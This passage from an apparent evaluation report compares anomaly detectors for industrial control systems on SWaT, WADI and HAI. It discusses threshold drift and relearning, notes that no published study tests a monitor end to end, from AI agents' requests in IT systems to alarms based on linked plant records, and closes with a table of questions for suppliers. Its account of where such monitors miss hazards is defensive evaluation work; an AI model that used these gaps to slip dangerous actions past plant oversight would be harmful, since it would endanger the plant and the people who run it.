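| TranAD | 0.428 | 0.583 | 0.907 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 0.886 | 0.838 |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 0.675 | 0.865 |

TranAD did worst on SWaT and best on HAI, so a company that chose a detector from results on one dataset could end up with one that works poorly at its own plant. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier research that no type of detector is best everywhere.

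Even within one plant, a false-positive rate calculated on old data can be badly wrong a few days later. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of normal training readings would exceed it. On SWaT's later normal readings, the scores from four of the five detectors exceeded their thresholds 78% to 80% of the time, while GeCo's did so 1.3% of the time. The researchers calculated these scores themselves from each detector's residuals, so the figures don't measure how often the detectors' built-in alarms would sound.

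Relearning normal behaviour raised GDN's AUROC on WADI from 0.450 to 0.785, but lowered GeCo's on SWaT from 0.887 to 0.518. SWaT contains a ten-hour attack, which a detector can learn as normal. Across the 15 combinations, the average AUROC was 0.751 with no relearning, 0.759 with relearning every time, and 0.809 with relearning only where a check suggested that the old baseline no longer fitted. However, the check used each complete recording, which a live monitor wouldn't have. In a small trial on batch processes, relearning improved results for only 5 of the 17 recordings where the check recommended it.

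A scoring method with a higher AUROC can still raise more false alarms. On HAI, the researchers scored the same GDN output in two ways, with AUROCs of 0.890 and 0.842, and set both thresholds to target a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The first method caught 72% of attack readings but flagged 2.19% of normal ones. The second caught 38% and flagged 0.51%.

### Testing the whole chain

A complete test would start with agents' requests in the IT systems, follow their effects into the plant, and check whether the monitor finds the combination of the two in the linked records. Published tests cover parts of this chain. Li and colleagues and Sistla and colleagues tested sequence rules on agents doing software tasks. Rimal and Zavrak tested baselines on agents' records. Carcano tested checks of the physical state on a laboratory rig, and Lin and colleagues tested such checks on a simulated power grid.

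D'Agati and colleagues came closest to joining the two sides, but they tested only whether a check stops a single outdated command. They did not test whether a monitor detects a danger when the evidence is spread across a maintenance system, a SCADA log and a scheduler. None of these studies measures how well a monitor links such records.

Even research confined to the plant rarely combines process readings with network traffic. Among the papers that used public datasets, Lamberts and colleagues counted 102 that used process readings, 81 that used network traffic and 19 that used both.

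The water company should therefore plan to run the complete test itself in the second stage. It can't calculate the result by multiplying the scores of the parts, because their errors may coincide.

### Questions for a supplier or an internal team

| Question | Answer that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the whole chain, from an agent's request to an alarm based on linked records? | Separate results for the parts, with no plan to test them together |
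| What is the recall for each kind of hazardous combination, and on how many cases? | One overall figure, or no cases that span several agents and several days |
| Who designed the test cases? | Only the people who wrote the rules or trained the detector |
| How many false alarms a day did the monitor raise on our own records? | A percentage without a unit, or a figure from another plant |
| Did the scoring use point adjustment, and what do random scores achieve under the same method? | "We don't know", or only adjusted scores |
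| How did the monitor perform at a plant it wasn't trained on? | No such test, and no offer to retrain and test it on our data |
| How long can an alarm take in the worst case, including overnight imports? | An average, or a time that leaves too little for the response |
| What share of records does the monitor link to the right equipment, for each source system? | One overall share, or a figure that leaves out unmatched records |
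| How large an error can build up unnoticed at the false-alarm rate you promise? | "None" |
| What does the monitor do when a log stops arriving? | It assumes that nothing has changed |
| What happens to the plant if each response is triggered by mistake? | Nobody has tried it, or a response shortens the warning time |
| What makes you repeat the tests? | Only a fixed date, regardless of changes to the plant, the agents or their models |
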